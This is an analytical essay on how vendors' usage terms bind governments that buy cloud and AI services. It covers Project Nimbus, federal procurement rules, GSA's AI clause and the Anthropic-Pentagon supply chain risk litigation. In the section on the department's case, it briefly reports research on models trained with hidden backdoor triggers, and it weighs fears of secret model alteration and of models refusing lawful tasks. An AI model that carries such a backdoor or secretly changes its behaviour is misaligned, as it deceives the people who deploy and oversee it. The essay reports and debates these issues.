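Google and Amazon appear to have given up the power that Microsoft used. In 2021 they signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, for at least seven years. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a reprint of another investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, describes the terms based on leaked finance ministry documents. The companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use violates their terms of service, and they face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they do. Israel may use any service as long as it doesn't infringe copyright, resell the technology or break Israeli law, which makes this an "all lawful uses" term under which the customer also makes the law.

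Israeli officials had worried that a foreign court order or pressure from employees and shareholders might lead the companies to cut Israel off. They also worried that a court might order a company to hand over Israel's data and forbid it to tell Israel. The contract reportedly requires the company to secretly signal such an order by paying Israel an amount based on the dialling code of the country that issued it, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States or 3,900 for Italy.

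Google said the implication that it was involved in anything illegal was "false", but would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. It said it had been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern the contract, and that "nothing has changed". That could be literally true even if the leaked terms are genuine, because The Intercept had reported that Google and Israel agreed on an "adjusted" set of policies for Nimbus. Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law and said the agreements were confidential.

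Accepting these terms reportedly helped Google and Amazon win the contract over Microsoft. If Unit 8200 did move its archive to Amazon, it moved to a supplier that had promised four years earlier not to cut it off.

Amazon says it has no "visibility" into what its customers run. It repeated this in November 2026, when the Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud to use Rekognition, the company's face-recognition service. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the department reportedly notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024. If so, Amazon didn't need to look inside the customer's account to learn about it. The military declined to comment.

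### Amazon's pause and Twitter's ban

Amazon had earlier stopped American police from using Rekognition. Civil liberties groups and some employees began asking for this in 2018, but Amazon kept selling it to them. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. But in January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed, in a list of its AI systems, that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition.

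Twitter restricted government users through Dataminr, a company that scanned every public tweet and alerted its clients to breaking events. Twitter owned about 5% of Dataminr and supplied the data it depended on. In May 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had made Dataminr stop serving American intelligence agencies. A former deputy director of the NSA called it hypocritical to refuse the government a service that private firms could buy. The FBI signed up for Dataminr's alerts later that year, and in 2020 The Intercept reported that the company had helped police follow the George Floyd protests. Twitter and Dataminr denied that news alerts were surveillance, so they did not treat the alerts as violating Twitter's ban on surveillance.

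### Who made the companies act?

Employees and investors helped push Microsoft to investigate the Israeli military's use of its technology, but their pressure didn't lead it to find any violations. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025, the month the first review cleared the Israeli military. In July, 60 investors demanded a review of how Microsoft oversees customers that misuse its AI, but together they held only $80 million in shares of a company then worth more than $3 trillion. The decisive evidence came from leaked documents and confidential sources, so insiders probably did more by talking to journalists than by protesting. Similarly, outside investigators exposed the misuse of spyware.

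Employees at Google have had less lasting success. In 2018 thousands of them objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. When employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, Google fired dozens of people. In October 2026 a group of employees at DeepMind, its AI division, resigned over military sales, according to *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, 2026). They said oversight of how customers used the technology was inadequate and that colleagues were afraid to criticise it. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google's managers could not suspend service to Israel without a penalty even if they agreed with the protesters.

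Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) called the cut-off "an important first step" but argued that Microsoft had ample reason to look harder at its Israeli business much earlier. Smith wrote that Microsoft applies its rule against mass surveillance "in every country around the world", yet it enforced the rule against Unit 8200 only after a newspaper obtained internal Microsoft documents. Another country's intelligence agency could be storing intercepted calls on Azure without consequence because nobody has leaked the evidence. Enforcing the rule only after leaks is unfair to the customer that gets caught and gives other customers a reason to be more secretive.

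Selective enforcement is a better argument for checking more customers than for ignoring a well-supported report, because a company that waited to identify every offender would never act. EFF wants Google and Amazon to suspend services when there is a credible risk of serious harm, without waiting for definitive proof, and calls their inaction "willful blindness". This would catch more abuses, but enforcement could still be selective because companies often learn of credible risks from the press.

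Regularly checking the billing records of all military and intelligence customers would be fairer. Covington's investigation showed that a company can do this without reading customers' files. Some customers would object and might move to a competitor that promises never to cut them off. Others may try to do without foreign suppliers. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned of the risks of relying on foreign AI companies and called for independent data centres.

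## Can a seller's terms legally bind a government?

Microsoft switched off the services to Israel's defence ministry without going to court, leaving the ministry to object. A company that sells to the US government usually has less freedom. Its terms can become part of a binding federal contract, but procurement rules remove much of its power to enforce them, and a court will normally award it money rather than order the agency to stop.

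### How a vendor's licence enters a federal contract

Federal agencies generally buy commercial software under the licence the vendor customarily offers the public, according to *12.212 Computer software* (2026), a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases. The exceptions are licences that conflict with federal law or don't "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs". Vendors don't have to give the government wider rights than the public gets unless they agree to.

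A licence that bans tracking protesters, for example, can bind an agency if the vendor's other customers accept the same ban and the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, puts the licence in the contract. An employee who clicks "I agree" on a website usually can't commit the agency. A contracting officer who decides that the ban doesn't suit the agency's needs can ask the vendor to drop it, or can buy from someone else.

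The government has been rewriting this rulebook since 2025. Schwabe's *Part 12* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, lists the software rule at 12.107. The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, has used the new version since November 2025. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) adopted it from February 2026 and refers the department's officers to a separate section, 227.7202, for software policy. Under the long-standing text of that section, the military gets only the rights in the licence and must negotiate for more. The rewrite isn't final, and officials proposed only the first four of 12 formal rules in June 2026, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

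### The terms that agencies strike out

Agencies have long objected to parts of vendors' standard agreements. GSA proposed a rule on them in 2015 and adopted a list of terms it would not honour in 2018. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Commercial Supplier Agreements Coalition Comments* (2015) reproduces the proposed rule. According to AccessAgility, a vendor, NASA's technology purchasing programme treats a similar list of terms as non-compliant in any kind of agreement. The table simplifies GSA's 2018 list, which the rewrite may renumber or reword.

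| Vendor's usual term | What GSA does with it |
|---|---|
| Disputes go to a state court, a foreign court or binding arbitration | Deletes it, so federal law decides where disputes go |
| The customer covers the vendor's legal losses | Deletes it, because officials can't promise money that Congress hasn't approved |
| The vendor can change the terms whenever it likes | Requires the government's agreement to any important change |
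| The vendor can audit the customer | Allows it, at the vendor's expense |
| The vendor can suspend a customer that breaks the terms | Makes the vendor keep working while it pursues a claim, unless the contract allows suspension |

GSA's list allows restrictions on use but removes the usual ways of enforcing them. The last row matters most. Israel had to negotiate with Google and Amazon for a promise not to suspend service, while American agencies get something similar from their standard terms. The rule on changes to terms also matters, because AI developers often revise their usage policies.

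### Why a breach usually yields money

A vendor that thinks an agency has broken a contract first files a claim with the contracting officer. If the officer denies it, the vendor can go to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims, whose main power is to award money. Other federal courts can order officials to stop breaking the law, but they usually dismiss a suit that is really about a contract. Anthropic could get a ruling from Judge Lin because its suit alleged retaliation rather than a breach of its usage policy.

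Patents and copyrights don't let a seller stop the US government from using its technology. A court may order a private infringer to stop, but under the federal statute 28 U.S.C. § 1498, an owner whose patent or copyright the government infringes can sue it only for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same applies when a contractor infringes with the government's consent, a protection that Congress strengthened in 1918 so that patent suits would not hold up war production. The statute would let the US army use even the Broad Institute's privately funded patents.

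A government that breaks a seller's terms can end up paying little in damages. The German company Bitmanagement sued the US Navy for installing its graphics software on hundreds of thousands of computers, originally claiming $596 million. In 2021 an appeals court agreed that the Navy had infringed the company's copyright, because it had not tracked users as the licence required. The trial court then awarded $154,400, based on how many people had actually used the program, and the appeals court upheld that amount in 2025.

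### What a vendor could get in court

Suppose an AI developer sells a federal police agency a year's access to its model for $12 million. The contract bans using the model to track protesters. Six months later, an agency employee tells the developer that one unit is doing so.

The developer would like to cut the unit off that day. If its contract follows GSA's list and includes no right to suspend, the developer has to keep the service running while it files a claim. It could stop anyway and argue that the agency's breach released it. But if a court later disagreed, the agency could treat the developer as the party in breach and charge it the extra cost of a replacement.

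| What the developer asks for | Likely result |
|---|---|
| An order to stop the tracking | Refused |
| Deletion of the agency's results | Refused |
| Damages for breach | Only losses it can prove |
| Damages for harm to its reputation | Very unlikely |

Even damages may be close to nothing, because the agency has paid in full. If the developer would have allowed the tracking for another $1 million, its claim is worth about that much, but if it would never have allowed the tracking, a court has no market price to use. The contract would probably expire before any judgment.

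Copyright might not help the developer either. An agency that sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers isn't copying the model. It has a copy only if the developer installs the model on the agency's own network, and even then § 1498 limits the developer's remedy to compensation.

Developers in this market also often sell through resellers, so they may have no contract with the agency. The software company Avue sold this way, and in 2024 a federal appeals court allowed it to bring its claim before a contract board without deciding whether its licence was a contract with the government. Secrecy is another common obstacle, because the evidence may never reach a judge. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because deciding the case would have exposed military secrets.

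The protesters might do better in court than the developer. If they find out about the tracking and it violates their constitutional rights, they can ask an ordinary federal court to stop it, whether or not it breaches the developer's usage policy.

### Ending the contract or compelling the sale

The government can terminate a contract for convenience, which means ending it whenever that suits the government, without proving a breach. It then pays for the work done and reasonable closing costs, but not for the profit the vendor expected from the remaining work. In the example, an agency tired of the developer's complaints could leave after six months for about $6 million plus closing costs, but the developer has no matching right to leave.

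Standard commercial terms require both sides to agree to any change, so an agency can't delete a usage policy on its own during a contract. But the agency can threaten to end the contract, which often makes that protection weak, at least for a vendor that needs the business.

The Defense Production Act, by contrast, lets the president force companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Deliberately refusing is a crime. The law dates from the Korean War, and Congress renews it for limited periods.

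Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic raised the question of whether a priority order can also change the seller's terms or the product itself. No court appears to have answered it. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't sell. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms and that it had never sold Claude without them. The government could have replied that terms of sale cover price and delivery, not what a buyer does later. It could also have pointed to the president's separate power under the Act to allocate goods and services on conditions he thinks necessary.

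An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend than an order to deliver an existing one. The company would have to build something new, and it might also object that the government was dictating its speech.

### "Any lawful use" and the GSA clause

The simplest way for a government to avoid a seller's limits is to write the contract terms itself. The department and AI developers were already at odds over the scope of use in late 2025, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. Hegseth's January 2026 memo gave officials 180 days to get "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to *Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the reseller Carahsoft. With that term in the contract, the developer in the example would have no grounds to sue unless the tracking was illegal.

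GSA tried to go further for civilian purchases. In March 2026 it drafted a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms. But GSA said vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would apparently have had to remove filters that enforced its policies, though it was unclear whether the clause allowed refusals trained into the model.

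The draft surprised contractors. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that GSA had released it as part of an update to its purchasing contracts, not through ordinary rulemaking, and had left very little time for comment. After industry objected, GSA published a much narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the government's licence now covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order.

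GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its own rules that officers can use before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on 19 October, that officers may add it to existing contracts, and that GSA has given no dates for the formal rule. Her account of the changes since June doesn't mention that the broad licence was restored, so the final clause probably still omits it. The government can now suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.

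The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor can therefore best protect a usage restriction by getting it written into the scope of the contract. A link to a web page that the vendor can edit gives much weaker protection.

The clause may also make breaches harder to find. GSA now defines "government usage context" to include records that result from an agency's use of a model and could be used to infer its nonpublic activities. Covington found evidence against Unit 8200 in roughly this kind of record. If GSA's limits on using government data cover such records, an American vendor could have trouble investigating a federal customer the way Microsoft investigated Unit 8200.

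### Suing a foreign state

To sue a foreign government that breaks its terms, a seller must overcome sovereign immunity, which in many countries has an exception for commercial activity. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992) that whether an act is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose, so even a contract to buy bullets is commercial. A spyware company could probably sue a foreign ministry in a US court for an unpaid bill if the deal had a close enough connection to the United States.

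Suing a government over misuse is harder. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), an American who had worked at a Saudi hospital said that police had jailed and tortured him. The US Supreme Court held that Saudi Arabia was immune because policing is a sovereign act, even if the events began with a job contract. A seller might succeed by suing for breach of the sales contract, but a victim of surveillance has no such contract to rely on.

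Winning a lawsuit against a government doesn't guarantee payment, because creditors usually can't seize embassies, military equipment or central bank reserves. In 2012 a hedge fund with unpaid judgments against Argentina got a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine navy ship, but two months later an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it. A seller can ask for a written waiver of immunity, and many loan agreements contain one, but nobody has tested whether a waiver in a software licence like Hacktivismo's would work. In Britain a court can't normally order a foreign state to stop doing something unless that state has agreed in writing.

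Sellers therefore rely on cutting off service. NSO can disconnect a system in a day, whereas a lawsuit would take years, reveal a customer NSO prefers to keep secret, and let its opponents demand details of how its Pegasus spyware works.

### Should contracts set public policy?

Legal scholars were debating government by contract long before AI developers had usage policies. In *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003), Jody Freeman argued that governments could use contracts to make private companies accept public duties such as fairness and openness. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger warned that an agency buying a machine-learning system can adopt policy choices the vendor built into it, without the public participation that a new regulation would require.

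Contracts have advantages as a way to limit AI. Vendors and agencies can agree on one in weeks, and it can cover uses that legislators haven't considered. The developer may also know better than the buyer where its model fails. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on Hegseth's January memo, suggests another reason for vendor limits. It criticises the memo for treating testing and other oversight as obstacles that a new board can waive, and argues that "any lawful use" language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. If the department relaxes its own checks while removing the vendor's, fewer people are left to catch mistakes.

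Vendors and officials negotiate these limits in private, and the limits can differ from one supplier to the next. Only the vendor can enforce its terms, and it may care more about renewing the contract than about enforcing them. The people a limit protects usually can't sue under it and may never learn it existed.

Governments can also use contracts to make vendors follow policies that no legislature passed. Because of a presidential order, GSA's drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually. GSA removed most of it, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the milder wording that replaced it could still help an administration "advance a certain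 political agenda" with its vendors.

A statute would bind an agency whichever model it bought, and Congress would have to debate the statute in public. But a vendor can't wait for Congress to act when an agency asks it to sign a contract this month.

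## What happened when Anthropic kept two limits on military use?

Anthropic tried to use a contract to keep its Claude models out of lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit describes lethal autonomous warfare as warfare in which a model could pick out a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the weapon by itself. These limits would have seemed mild a few years earlier, when the large AI developers' published rules forbade much more.

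### How the developers' rules loosened

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when OpenAI deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic began letting selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence with Claude, but still forbade them to use it for weapons or domestic surveillance. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. In 2025 Google dropped its promises not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

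By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic's two bans applied even where the law allowed the use. In February 2026 xAI reportedly accepted an "all lawful uses" term for classified work. By then Google and OpenAI had put models on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff, under unpublished contracts. Hegseth told Anthropic that month that his other vendors had "never raised" its concerns. He said this while bargaining, but nothing public from those companies contradicted him.

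### From trusted supplier to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the relationship went well at first. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. Anthropic's $200 million agreement followed in July, and in August the company agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Both bans were in force throughout, and the department had not identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

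The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two bans. For three months from December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

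Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, and a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might buy location records from a data broker and have a model turn them into profiles of millions of people, which no team of analysts would have time to do. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

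A disagreement about a real military operation made matters worse. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a comment to one of the department's software suppliers. Press reports have linked the complaint to the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the operation's morality, its legality or Claude's ability to do the work. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

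On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger to the military, while invoking the Act implies that the military can't do without it. On 26 February Amodei published a statement saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

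President Trump issued his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase out Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which host its models and also sell to the Pentagon. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for that ban.

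Agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Yet on 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach a deal.

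### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work on 27 February. According to its published account, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added within days that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement stated that the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

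| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the department rejected) | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance |
| OpenAI | Barred where law or department policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Google (as reported) | Not intended without appropriate human oversight | Mass surveillance not intended without appropriate human oversight |
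| xAI (as reported) | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's. The department's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is not a ban on autonomous weapons. The department can also loosen that policy, which would weaken OpenAI's limit without a contract amendment. The two companies' limits on surveillance are closer. OpenAI's amended wording covers purchased data, the case that worried Amodei, but its references to intention and existing law leave the department room to argue about what is prohibited.

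In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was describing a rival that had just taken his customer, and he apologised for the memo's tone. But OpenAI said that it would run its models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters on them and involve employees with security clearances. If it did, the department accepted more continuing control from OpenAI over a working model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. This makes it harder to believe that a supplier's technical control was the department's main objection to Anthropic.

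### The case for the department

A military commander needs to know before an operation starts whether the software will work as instructed. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but an officer under attack might not have time to find the right executive.

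The department also feared sabotage during an operation, the main risk in the four-page memo that Michael wrote to support the designation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a deployed model, the government's lawyers said that such access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it, so that the model followed the company's moral judgments regardless of the contract.

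That fear has some technical basis. Claude, like other large models, is a black box, meaning that nobody can read its rules off its internal numbers. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that a model can be trained to behave well until it meets a particular trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. Testing could miss such a trigger. But the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded before Judge Rita Lin that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box model. According to the department, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because officials no longer trusted it.

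The department's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that a customer can't always predict how a model will apply a general principle to an unfamiliar order. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a written constitution of such principles, including weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. They are harder to plan around than a contractual ban, which a customer can look up. Defense News reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, was worried by the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

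The department also argued that the government should choose among lawful uses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the department's side in the D.C. Circuit, but he agreed with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic had better evidence on the sabotage question, in unrebutted declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. A deployed Claude model is static, so it can't change or degrade on its own. Anthropic can't update it like a phone app and has to train a new model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers then test the new model, including on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the department decides when to start using it.

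This applies only to copies that run on the department's systems. Anthropic can switch off models it hosts for ordinary customers. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of these models, and developers in India lost access overnight.

Anthropic's argument about reliability is also hard to dismiss, because a developer knows from its own tests where a model fails. If a manufacturer said a helicopter wasn't safe to fly in a storm, few people would accuse it of trying to run the air force. The comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic's main objection there was that the law gives Americans too little protection, and engineers have no special authority on that question, though the company also said that Claude might gather too much. Many people would still rather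 have a company refuse than see an agency exploit a gap in the law before Congress notices it.

Neither side has said publicly who would decide when analyzing foreign intelligence that happens to include Americans' messages becomes mass surveillance. If Anthropic decided, it would have the kind of say over operations that Michael complained about. But Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, so in practice the department would have decided, and the ban would have restrained it only as much as it wanted to be restrained.

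Anthropic had unusually broad support in the D.C. Circuit. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting it, as did industry associations, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. The officers' support matters most here because they had run the institution that Anthropic's limits allegedly endangered.

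### Two statutes

The two laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic define a supply chain risk differently, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit hear disputes under the newer one. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both suits on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
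| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary, for national security systems | The head of an agency, for its information technology |
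| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

Under either law, Hegseth had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available.

The courts' early rulings differed. On 26 March Lin suspended the government's measures while the case continued. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities* reported that Michael responded that the administration still considered Anthropic a risk. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. With the war against Iran under way, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"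 against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Both sides agreed that the written record was enough, as Parloff noted in his Lawfare coverage of the July hearing, so Lin decided the case without a trial. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its position openly, and a supplier doesn't become an adversary of the United States by insisting on a contract term.

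She also found that the department had broken its own rules. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. He finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record shows anyone considered one. The department could, for instance, have used its normal purchasing powers to stop buying Claude.

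Lin's First Amendment ruling depended on the government's motive. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that the bans had been in place for two years without trouble and that the private negotiations had stayed polite. The threats began only after the quarrel became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

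The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin said this conflicted with the government's own theory of sabotage. If the danger was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, signing the contract would not have removed it. The department could reply that a supplier's willingness to sign shows whether it can be trusted, but that doesn't explain why Michael, in his email of 4 March, was still trying to buy from a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

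Lin struck down the § 3252 designation, set aside Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and blocked the agencies that had acted on Trump's order from enforcing it. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk reported that the department remained free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department

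Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, applied a law that doesn't mention adversaries. Its wording, "any person," includes an American company, and the majority read "manipulate" in a dictionary sense that requires no bad motive. On this reading, a supplier can create a supply chain risk by openly building restrictions into its product for reasons it thinks are good.

Lin had found no reason to think Anthropic might sabotage Claude, but the majority asked instead whether Claude might fail to do what the department needed. It relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, on refusals that government users had already encountered, and on the dispute about the military operation, which together, in its view, gave the department "ample support".

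The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. The known refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and didn't involve Claude Gov. Anthropic had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude Gov's performance. Nobody has claimed that Claude refused to do anything in the operation. But a court reviewing a national security judgment asks whether the secretary had reasonable grounds for it, not whether the court would have reached the same one. A model trained to refuse some requests does give him grounds to worry that it might refuse others.

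On free speech, the majority saw only a dispute over a contract term. But Lin was judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempted boycott as well as the exclusion, and those two are much harder to explain as a disagreement over one contract. Even so, the two courts drew opposite conclusions about why the same officials acted against the same company in the same week.

They also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, because no emergency prevented this. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons, and the majority was satisfied that the department had told Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. According to the D.C. Circuit's docket, the department did not decide Anthropic's request for reconsideration until early June, three months after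 the exclusion took effect.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI has said it will keep its safety filters on the models it supplies to the department. An agency head would still have to find that excluding such a company was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But if courts defer to that finding as readily as the majority did, suppliers will have to rely mainly on the goodwill of the officials they sell to.

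### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach. Katsas and Rao had focused on Claude's unpredictability, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, Henderson read the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might tamper with a product or steal data from it, and she pointed out that the law's history concerns hostile states.

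A common rule of interpretation supports her. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, and here "manipulate" comes after sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. A salesman telling a customer what a product won't do is not similar to those acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

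The majority has a good answer in the text, though. Congress put "maliciously" before one item in the list but not before "manipulate", which suggests that it knew how to require malice when it wanted to. The older law also said "an adversary", but in 2018 Congress wrote "any person". Henderson better explains why Congress passed the law, but it's less clear that her reading of what the words allow is better.

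A later presidential memo strengthens Anthropic's argument about milder measures. Constantin reports that the memo, issued in June, barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approved first. Such a rule addresses the fear of sabotage by any supplier without blacklisting anyone. It wouldn't have satisfied officials who thought Anthropic would break the rule in secret, and it does nothing about refusals already trained into a model.

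### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that the panel's decision puts other American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

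Appeals from Lin's rulings go to a different court, the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. The government appealed her March order there, but both sides asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Even if Anthropic won completely in the Ninth Circuit, the designation under the 2018 law would remain in place, since only the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court can overturn it.

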